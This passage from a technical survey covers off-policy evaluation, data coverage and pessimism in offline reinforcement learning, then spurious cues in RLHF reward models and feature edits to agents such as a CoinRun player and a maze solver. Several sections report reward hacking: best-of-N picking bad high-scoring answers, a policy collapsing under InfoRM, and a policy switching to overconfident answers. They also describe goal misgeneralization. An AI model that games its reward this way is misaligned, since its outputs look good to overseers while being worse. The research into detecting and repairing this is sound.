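Here $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that π is in state s at step t, and $r_t^\pi(s)$ is the average reward for the actions π takes there. In the two-room flat, suppose the recordings come from the robot that crosses with probability 0.1 at each step, and the new robot crosses immediately. Weighting whole episodes uses only the 10% of recordings in which the old robot crossed at the first step, while weighting states uses all of them. With ratios averaged over the episode, each step in the study gets a weight of 2.6 and each step in the kitchen 0.15, which gives the correct return of 19.

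The engineer doesn't know how often π will visit each state, but can estimate it by counting where each action led in the recordings and calculating forward from the start. Yin and colleagues compare the squared errors of several estimators when there are finitely many states and actions. With ordinary importance weighting, the error can grow exponentially with H. It grows as H³ with state weights, and as H², the theoretical minimum, with separate transition estimates for each action. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that state weights can have a higher variance than episode weights over a finite horizon.

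### States and actions missing from the data

The concentrability coefficient measures coverage by the largest density ratio over all states and actions:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

where $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of the data with action a in state s. In the one-state environment, $C_\pi$ is 2 for every deterministic policy, however long the episode. Jiang and Xie derive error bounds that grow only with the square root of $C_\pi$, for methods that learn $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

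If π reaches a state or takes an action that never appears in the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite. Suppose the recordings come from a robot that always stays in the kitchen, and the study is worth two points per step in one flat and nothing in another. A robot that goes straight to the study earns 19 points in the first flat and 1 in the second. The recordings from the two flats are identical, so any method gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong by at least nine points in one of them.

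The copycat driver from the imitation example has the same problem, because it keeps braking at a green light and the expert never does. Its concentrability coefficient is infinite, so without further assumptions the recordings don't determine the driver's return.

A neural network produces a value even for an action it has never seen. The extrapolation error is especially harmful because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) criticises algorithms for ignoring the accuracy of these estimates when choosing actions. It proposes choosing only among actions that a generative model considers likely in the data, so that the new policy visits states and actions similar to those in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the algorithms of the time on Atari games, using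 data from a single policy. They did worse than both DQN trained by playing and the policy that had gathered the data. A version of the 2018 paper's method did better than the other offline algorithms.

### When good features and balanced data are not enough

An infinite density ratio doesn't always prevent old data from being used to evaluate a new policy, because features can connect unfamiliar states to familiar ones. Last-layer retraining also relies on features. If the network has already learned the ones it needs, a small balanced data set is enough to fit a new last layer. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that the analogous claim for policies is false, since good features and a small, balanced data set don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a new policy's value.

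They make two generous assumptions. A feature map φ turns each state and action into d numbers, and a linear last layer on these features can represent the values of every policy exactly:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=(\theta_h^{\pi})^\top\phi(s,a)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and step }h$$

The data also cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Formally, feature vectors have length at most 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$ is 1/d, the highest possible. For a single step, estimating θ is ordinary linear regression. The squared error in θ shrinks in proportion to d/n, and the predictions are accurate on any test distribution, even for states missing from the data.

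For any algorithm, there is an environment with H steps that meets both assumptions but where the algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples just to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. With d = 20 and H = 10, that is 10¹⁰ samples.

The proof constructs such an environment. With these numbers, each of its ten levels has ten ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only the ordinary states, with both actions equally common, and each of the 20 combinations has its own feature direction. One action leads to the special state on the next level, and the other leads to the next ordinary state in the same column. From a special state, the agent can only reach the next special state. The feature vector of a special state is the sum of ten ordinary vectors divided by √10, which fixes its value:

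$$Q(\text{special})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\sum_{c=1}^{10}Q(\text{ordinary state }c,\ \text{action leading to special})$$

The ten values in the sum are equal, so the special state's value is √10, or about 3.2, times each of them. On the last level, every ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of $r_0$. A policy that starts in the first special state then has a value of $10^5 r_0$, which is 0 if $r_0$ is 0 and 1 if $r_0$ is 0.00001. All other rewards in the data are zero either way, so an algorithm can distinguish the two cases only by detecting a difference of 0.00001 in the average last-level reward, which takes about 10¹⁰ samples.

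The standard algorithm fits the values at the last step by regression, uses them as targets for the step before, and works backwards to the start. On each level, one action from every ordinary state leads to the same special state, so the ten value estimates for that action all inherit the error in that special state's value. By the formula above, the error for the special state one level up is √10 times this shared error. Over ten levels, an error can grow by a factor of 10⁵. Last-layer retraining avoids this growth because a photograph's label doesn't come from an earlier fit.

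This is partly the support problem again, because the special states are missing from the data. Wang and colleagues also give a version in which one fixed policy gathers all the data and visits special states, but never takes the action that the new policy takes there. This version needs on the order of $(d/2-1)^{H/2}$ samples, about 59,000 for the same d and H. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) then proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that even a finite concentrability coefficient does not guarantee a manageable sample size when the only other assumption is that the model can represent the true values.

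Evaluation becomes feasible again under stronger conditions, such as a small shift. If the features that π produces at the next step are at most $C_h$ times as strong in any direction as those in the data, the error bound contains the product of all the $C_h$. Ten factors of 1.1 multiply to about 2.6, but in the hard environment each factor is about 10.

Another condition is completeness, which requires that the reward plus any linear estimate of the next value is also linear in the features. In the hard environment, this holds for the true values but fails if the estimate is even slightly off. With completeness and good feature coverage, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer model can violate completeness more severely, whereas adding features never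 worsens a classifier's best possible fit.

An engineer who can run the policy needs neither condition, because they can use measured returns in place of the estimated targets. A polynomial number of samples is then enough.

The theorem concerns a worst case, so it doesn't show how common such environments are. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments using features from networks already trained on the same task, which should be close to ideal. Errors still grew substantially, and the methods were stable only under extremely mild shifts.

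### A coverage measure that includes the dynamics

A smaller example shows that errors can grow even with ordinary feature coverage. Suppose a state with feature value 1 leads to a state with feature value 2, and the data contain only the first state. Their estimated values are θ and 2θ. With reward r and discount factor γ, θ must satisfy θ = r + 2γθ. Each round of regression multiplies any error in θ by 2γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, even with unlimited data.

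The LSTDQ algorithm solves the equation directly and gets θ = r/(1−2γ). At γ = 0.45, this is 10r, so an error in the measured reward produces an error ten times as large in θ. At γ = 0.5, the equation reduces to θ = r + θ, which does not determine θ.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a coverage measure that detects this:

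$$C_\phi^{\pi}=(1-\gamma)^2\,\mathbb E\left[(v^\top\phi)^2\right],\quad\text{where}\quad A^\top v=\phi_0\quad\text{and}\quad A=\mathbb E\left[\phi\,(\phi-\gamma\phi')^\top\right]$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start, and φ and φ′ are the features of successive steps, with π choosing the later action. If the process starts in the first state, the measure is about 30 at γ = 0.45 and infinite at γ = 0.5, while the ordinary measure of feature coverage, $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$, equals 1 in both cases. Amortila and colleagues prove that for large samples, LSTDQ's error in the estimated return is proportional to $\sqrt{C_\phi^\pi/n}$. The result requires only that A be invertible and that the evaluated policy's values be linear in the features. It is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the coverage measure can be very large.

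Coverage also matters when an agent learns from an expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that a lower bound for learning from fixed recordings no longer applies if every policy the learner might output visits each state at most $C_\infty$ times as often as the expert does. The number of recordings needed then grows with the fourth power of $C_\infty$, or with its square if the class of value functions is convex.

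### Pessimism

In offline learning, the learner chooses a policy using the same data that produced the errors in its value estimates, so the chosen policy is correlated with those errors. Evaluating one fixed policy doesn't have this problem. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this correlation spurious in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, but they aren't referring to a misleading input feature like the grass behind a cow.

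Overestimation can occur even in a single decision. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data. Another 99 actions appear once each, and their rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for the good action is very close to 1, but the highest of the 99 single rewards is typically about 2.5. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore almost always picks one of the 99 worse actions. Each action's estimate is correct on average, but the estimate for the chosen action is typically about 2.5 too high.

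For longer episodes, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the learner underestimates the reward plus its own estimate of the next value. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its loss compared with the best policy π* satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}$$

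The spurious correlation consists of overestimates along the learned policy's path, and the intrinsic uncertainty consists of underestimates along the best policy's path. Pessimism removes the spurious correlation by subtracting a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from every estimate, large enough that with high probability no estimate remains too high. With a penalty of 4 divided by the square root of the number of observations, the good action scores 0.96 and the luckiest of the others about −1.5. In a longer task, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts the penalty before it chooses each action. Jin and colleagues prove that

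$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path. Without pessimism, Jiang and Xie's corresponding bound contains the largest $C_\pi$ of any candidate policy. If every sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to a different final state, this largest $C_\pi$ is at least 2²⁰ for any dataset.

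Pessimism therefore discourages the agent from entering states that the data don't cover, which debiasing methods don't do. Like group DRO, it optimizes for a worst case, but over all environments consistent with the data instead of all mixtures of groups. It also evaluates each policy on the states that policy would visit.

Pessimism can make the learner reject good actions that are rare in the data. If an action with an average reward of 3 appears only once, its score is typically about −1, so the learner chooses the action worth 1 instead. A pessimistic robot with recordings only from the kitchen stays there and earns 10 points instead of 19. If it then learns only from its own runs, it never gathers the data that would change this. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty, so better algorithms cannot fully replace the missing data.

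Jiang and Xie describe a milder version, which maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy instead of the worst-case return. If the reference is the policy that gathered the data, the learned policy does at least as well, provided the true environment is among those considered.

The penalty is also hard to compute for neural networks, because reliable error bounds for individual predictions are difficult to obtain beyond linear models. Engineers often compute the penalty from the network's last-layer features as if the model were linear, which invalidates the guarantee.

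### Coverage in language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, such as the version they started from. Jiang and Xie consider this weak protection because the divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio between the two models. If the new model gives a response with probability 1% and the reference model gives it with probability $e^{-100}$, that response adds only 0.01 × (100 − 4.6), or about 0.95, to the divergence, although its density ratio is more than $10^{41}$.

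Choosing among a model's responses can go wrong in the same way as choosing among rarely tried actions. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score is selected. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that this can be optimal with the right N if the model covers good responses very well, but that a large N leads to reward hacking, where the selected responses score highly without being good. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's responses is bad but scores higher than all the others. Such a response is selected about 1% of the time when N is 10, and 63% of the time when N is 1,000. They also propose a pessimistic alternative that accepts or rejects responses at random with suitable probabilities, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

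Low coverage can also prevent a model from learning by trial and error. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes that pre-training, initial training on large amounts of text, makes later training possible mainly by giving good responses a non-negligible probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Success depended strongly on how likely the quotation was before this training, and models that lacked coverage, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, failed completely. If a response has a one-in-a-million probability, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of earning any reward. An agent that learns from its own runs therefore still needs some initial coverage, unless it gets more frequent rewards or demonstrations.

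### Equal returns from different cues

These theorems concern estimates of return, not which features a policy relies on. In the ordinary Frozen T-Maze, an agent that remembers the coloured signal and one that uses only its own location earn the same return, so even a perfect off-policy evaluation would give them the same score. Their returns differ when the maze has ice, but recordings from the ordinary maze don't show how ice changes the agent's movements.

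A low estimate doesn't identify the cue either. An accurate evaluation would show that the driver who waits for the brake light performs badly, but a driver who cannot recognise pedestrians might get the same score. The lower bound by Wang, Foster and Kakade involves no misleading cue, so removing such cues from a policy would not make its value easier to estimate.

Pessimism doesn't penalise reliance on a cue in familiar situations. In Key2Door, a trained agent that reaches the door almost always has the key, so its values there carry only a small penalty even if it has learned to ignore whether it has the key. To find out whether an agent uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature and see whether the action changes, as Suau and colleagues did with the coloured signal in the maze.

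## Repairing a reward model or an internal feature, then running the agent

An engineer who knows that a system relies on the wrong feature may want to repair only the part at fault, such as the model that supplies an agent's rewards or a few units inside the agent's network. Researchers have repaired both with methods like those used on classifiers. In some cases they then let the repaired system act, which is a harder test than evaluating it on a stored data set.

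### How length gets into a reward model

Developers rarely have a formula for a good answer from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt x, and a reward model r learns to give the preferred answer $y^+$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y^-$. The standard loss for one pair is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

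This is the loss of a two-class classifier whose input is a pair of answers. The policy, a language model, then trains to write high-scoring answers, usually with a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

Length is a spurious cue in this setting because people often prefer the longer answer. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of rated conversations in which the longer answer was preferred in 66% of test pairs. The table compares a rule that uses only length with the paper's standard and repaired reward models.

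| Model | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Standard reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

When the preferred answer was shorter, the standard model did worse than chance. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists flattery, particular concepts and demographic attributes as cues alongside length.

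Ranking accuracy doesn't show how strongly a policy will exploit a cue. If β is the weight of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the best policy under the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose long and short answers are equally good and equally common at first, but the reward model gives long ones an extra 0.3 points. With β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so its probability goes from 50% to 95%. On stored comparisons, the extra 0.3 changes a ranking only if the two scores were less than 0.3 apart without it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. In this example, doubling all the scores would leave the accuracy unchanged but multiply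 the odds by e⁶, or about 400.

The prompts stay the same throughout training, but the policy writes the answers that the reward model scores, so the shift in those answers is agent-induced.

### A separate head for length

ODIN puts two last layers, called heads, on the same features. One gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the scores to the human comparisons and adds a term for each answer's length L, where ρ is the correlation within a batch:

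$$\left|\rho(r^Q,L)\right|-\rho(r^L,L)$$

Minimizing this term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal. The engineer then discards the length head and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone. Like last-layer retraining, ODIN changes how a network weighs its features, but it trains the features at the same time.

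On stored answers, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Accuracy still differs by 37 points between pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The quality score may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, even if a correlation across all prompts doesn't show it. Longer answers may also be better on average.

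Chen and colleagues argue that the best test of a reward model is the policy trained with it. They trained policies with many settings, had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's, and plotted the results against average answer length. Above 210 tokens, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best ones trained with the standard reward model at the same length. This held for two reinforcement learning algorithms, even though the standard model's policies were tuned more. Eight students also compared answers from policies whose answers were similar in length, and they preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

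Comparing policies at equal length rules out length as the reason for these wins. The policies also kept their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But Chen and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work, so we can't tell from these results whether the policies had switched to another cue, such as a confident tone.

They also tried a simpler repair, which subtracts a multiple of the answer's length from the reward during policy training. The right multiple depends on how reward and length vary together, which shifts as the policy's answers change. The penalty helped, but less than the separate head.

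### Counterfactual pairs

ODIN requires the engineer to name the cue. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model which qualities, such as factual accuracy, matter for a question. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

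To teach the reward model to ignore other differences, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so length and layout should make no difference. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest at Δ = 0. *RRM* (2024) had already added training pairs to separate answers that fit the prompt from features that ignore it, and reports improvements in both test accuracy and the resulting policies.

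On RewardBench, a set of stored comparisons, the new method reached 87.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers directly. A standard model reached 81.2%, and one trained with RRM reached 82.5%. But when the same network scored each answer separately, the new method was about three points below RRM on the hardest chat questions.

Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling from a fixed language model, and GPT-4 judged the selected answers.

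| N | New method wins | Standard model wins | Ties | New method's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

As N grows and selection gets stronger, the new method's lead widens only because ties become rarer. It wins about two thirds of the untied cases at every N.

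But best-of-N is a mild form of optimization. An answer has to appear among the N samples before the reward model can pick it, so selection can make it at most N times as likely, which limits the density ratio to 32 at N = 32. Policy training has no such limit, and these results don't show how well the reward model would work under it.

### Similar accuracy, very different policies

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained both reward models and policies. Their method, CausalRM, splits the features of an answer into two parts, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. An adversarial head, which works like the second network in Wen and colleagues' copycat repair, pushes information about preferences out of $z^{nc}$. Another component has to reconstruct the original features from both parts,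 so the network cannot discard the remaining information.

They compared it with a standard reward model and two other methods. GoalRM changes how the features are learned, and InfoRM passes them through a bottleneck meant to keep only information relevant to preferences. The table gives averages for mathematics problems. The policy columns show how often the final answer was correct. "New sets" are problem collections outside the training data.

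| Reward model | Stored pairs, familiar sets | Stored pairs, new sets | Policy, familiar sets | Policy, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

On stored pairs from the new sets, InfoRM was half a point less accurate than the standard model, but its policy was 33 points worse. GoalRM was also slightly less accurate than the standard model, but its policy was more than five points better. An engineer choosing between InfoRM and GoalRM by their accuracy on these pairs would have picked InfoRM.

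InfoRM's predicted reward and the policy's true accuracy moved apart during training, which is typical of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues suggest that answer length may have contributed. On these problems, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias in conversation.

The collapse was specific to mathematics. In open-ended dialogue on familiar data, CausalRM's policy won 45.5% of comparisons against InfoRM's and lost 16.9%. It beat the standard model's policy by a wider margin, winning 54.8% and losing 12.1%. Another language model judged the comparisons and may have biases of its own.

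Yang and colleagues also planted an artificial cue related to flattery in the training data, putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered accuracy on familiar data by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

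This test used stored answers, so it measured how the reward model scores the phrase, not whether a policy would learn to write it. In mathematics, checking final answers can reveal serious harm from any cue. If CausalRM's policy had adopted a new cue that seriously harmed correctness, its accuracy should have fallen, but it rose. Accuracy would not reveal a harmless change of style.

Reweighting can also reduce a reward model's reliance on style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how upweighting each training pair would affect the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in "hard" pairs and the plainer style in "easy" pairs. They then retrain the model with weights that should lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy ones.

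With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The average hardly changed, but the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, as one would expect if the model relied less on style. The same weights also reduced style bias in smaller and larger versions of the model. But accuracy fell on safety questions that deserved an answer, and Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs. All these figures come from stored comparisons, and InfoRM shows how little one can learn about a policy from such figures.

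### When one cue replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues show directly that a policy can switch cues. They trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

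The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Many repairs estimate how strongly the reward depends on a cue in stored data and subtract that amount. If $\phi_i$ is the cue and $g_i$ is its estimated coefficient, the corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

By construction, the corrected reward has no linear dependence on the cue in those data, but it may have one in the answers the policy later writes. Suppose a corrected reward gives the same bonus to short and long answers and none to medium ones. If the stored data contain equally many short and long answers, the reward's correlation with length is zero. A policy that starts with medium answers can still earn the bonus by shifting to long ones. While it is writing a mix of medium and long answers, reward and length are positively correlated.

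*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a real case in which correcting for answer length reversed its effect on the policy. The reward came from a critic, a network that scores the policy's attempts, and its raw scores favoured short answers. The researchers trained a policy at each of four strengths of length correction. Answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction, 4.2% shorter and 12.8% longer at the two intermediate strengths, and 33.6% longer with full correction. After correction, the score still correlated negatively with length among correct answers and positively among incorrect ones.

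Stored comparisons can't show whether a repair has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, moving it to another cue and overcorrecting can all get identical scores on every metric computed from stored data, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. This can happen, for example, when two reward models agree on all the stored answers but differ on answers that only a trained policy would write.

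An evaluator can distinguish the three outcomes by testing trained policies, provided it also measures the other cues. This requires a list of cues in advance, much as group DRO requires group labels. If a harmful cue were missing from the list, the true reward would still fall, but the evaluator would not know which cue the policy had shifted to exploiting.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reports enough to confirm that the bias reduction succeeded. They recommend testing each repair with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

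Other work tries to make the reward model harder to exploit in general. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) notes that combining several reward models slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In its experiments, adversarial training made reward models more robust and led to better policies.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A repair can also target features inside a network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for a classifier that labels short biographies as professor or nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting and group DRO would not work here because they need examples of male nurses or female professors.

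The classifier used the internal activations of a small language model. Individual units in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. Marks and colleagues then estimated how the classifier's loss m would change if they set a feature to zero:

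$$\mathrm{IE}(f_i;x)=m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0)\big)-m(x)$$

This search found 67 features that affected the classifier. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They removed those 55 and tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The middle column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, where 50% is ideal.

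| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The additional training in the third row used the original, unbalanced biographies. With the 55 features removed, this training made the classifier better at recognizing professions without making it rely on gender again.

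Human judgement was important here. When the researchers instead used the balanced labels to remove the 55 features with the largest effect on gender prediction, profession accuracy was the same, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. Removing individual units instead of autoencoder features gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

Stored biographies are a fair test of this edit because the edit doesn't change which biographies the classifier receives. For an agent, even the list of features depends on which states the old policy visited. If $f_i$ is zero in all of those states, setting it to zero there changes nothing, so the search measures an effect of exactly zero, though the feature may still control the agent's behaviour in other states. An engineer who used kitchen images to find and remove the cleaning robot's false staircase feature could miss another feature that responds to the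 mirror in the study.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Running the edited agent avoids part of this problem, because the test then includes the states the edited agent reaches. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with an agent trained on CoinRun, the video game from the goal experiments. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and looked for directions in one network layer that affected the agent's estimate of success. Some of these directions responded to recognisable objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

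To blind the agent to an object with direction v, they changed the next layer so that it first multiplies each activation vector by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
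|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, but when the researchers removed the feature for enemies moving left, failures from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

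The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete. If the agent had become fully blind to buzzsaws, it should have failed about 32% of levels because of them, but the edit produced only 39% of the expected increase in failures. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the search missed.

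The rollouts measured this gap without anyone having to identify the missing features. However, they are a fairly easy test of agent-induced shift. A collision ends the level, so an agent that misses a buzzsaw doesn't spend hundreds of steps in unfamiliar states, as the cleaning robot does in the study. We also can't learn much from 10,000 levels about a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

Hilton and colleagues also designed the edits to make the agent worse. Removing a feature that the agent needs is a good way to check what the feature does, but it doesn't show that removing a misleading feature would improve an agent. They list improving agents by editing as an open question.

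Agents that most need this kind of repair may also be the hardest to edit. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, they completed over 99.9% of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. One such agent seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable after training on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues propose that varied training produces interpretable features, but consider this highly unproven.

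### Steering a maze agent

A maze-solving agent is closer to a case that needs repair, because it has an unwanted goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on mazes that always had cheese near the top-right corner. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes diverged helped predict where it went with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

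Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed where the routes diverged. It changed in 40% of mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze.

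These channels were also only part of the mechanism. Mini and colleagues measured the agent's average probability of taking each step on the direct path to a target. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese to the target gave a higher probability than either edit, so the network must also have used information about the cheese that the edits didn't change.

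They also built two steering vectors to add to or subtract from the layer's activations. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the corner vector is the difference between the activations in mazes whose reachable top-right point is higher or lower. They computed both vectors with the agent at its starting square, but applied the edit at every later square too.

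| Edit | Effect where the routes diverge |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Cheese less likely |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on going to the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | Corner more likely |
| Subtract the corner vector | Corner no less likely |

The two successful edits show that a vector computed in one state can still work in states the agent reaches later, but both edits moved the agent away from the intended goal. The two edits that should have repaired its behavior, strengthening its attraction to the cheese and weakening its attraction to the corner, did not do so.

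Researchers mainly evaluate these edits by action probabilities rather than by counts of completed mazes, and the two measures can differ a lot. If an agent takes the right step with probability 0.7 at each of 20 squares, it follows the whole path without a deviation less than 0.1% of the time, though it may still arrive after a detour. Researchers can query the edited network at every square of a maze, including squares the old policy never visited, but they can't test a robot in every situation it could encounter in a flat.

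Hilton and colleagues counted completed levels, but the features they removed were ones the agent needed. Mini and colleagues studied an unwanted goal but relied mainly on probabilities. Neither study's main results include a case where removing a misleading cue or a proxy goal led the agent to complete more episodes.

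## Training on the situations the agent reaches

An engineer can change the situations in which a network trains instead of editing the network afterwards. This is easy in CoinRun, where a program generates the levels and can put the coin anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a series of agents whose training differed only in how often the coin was in a random place instead of at the right-hand end.

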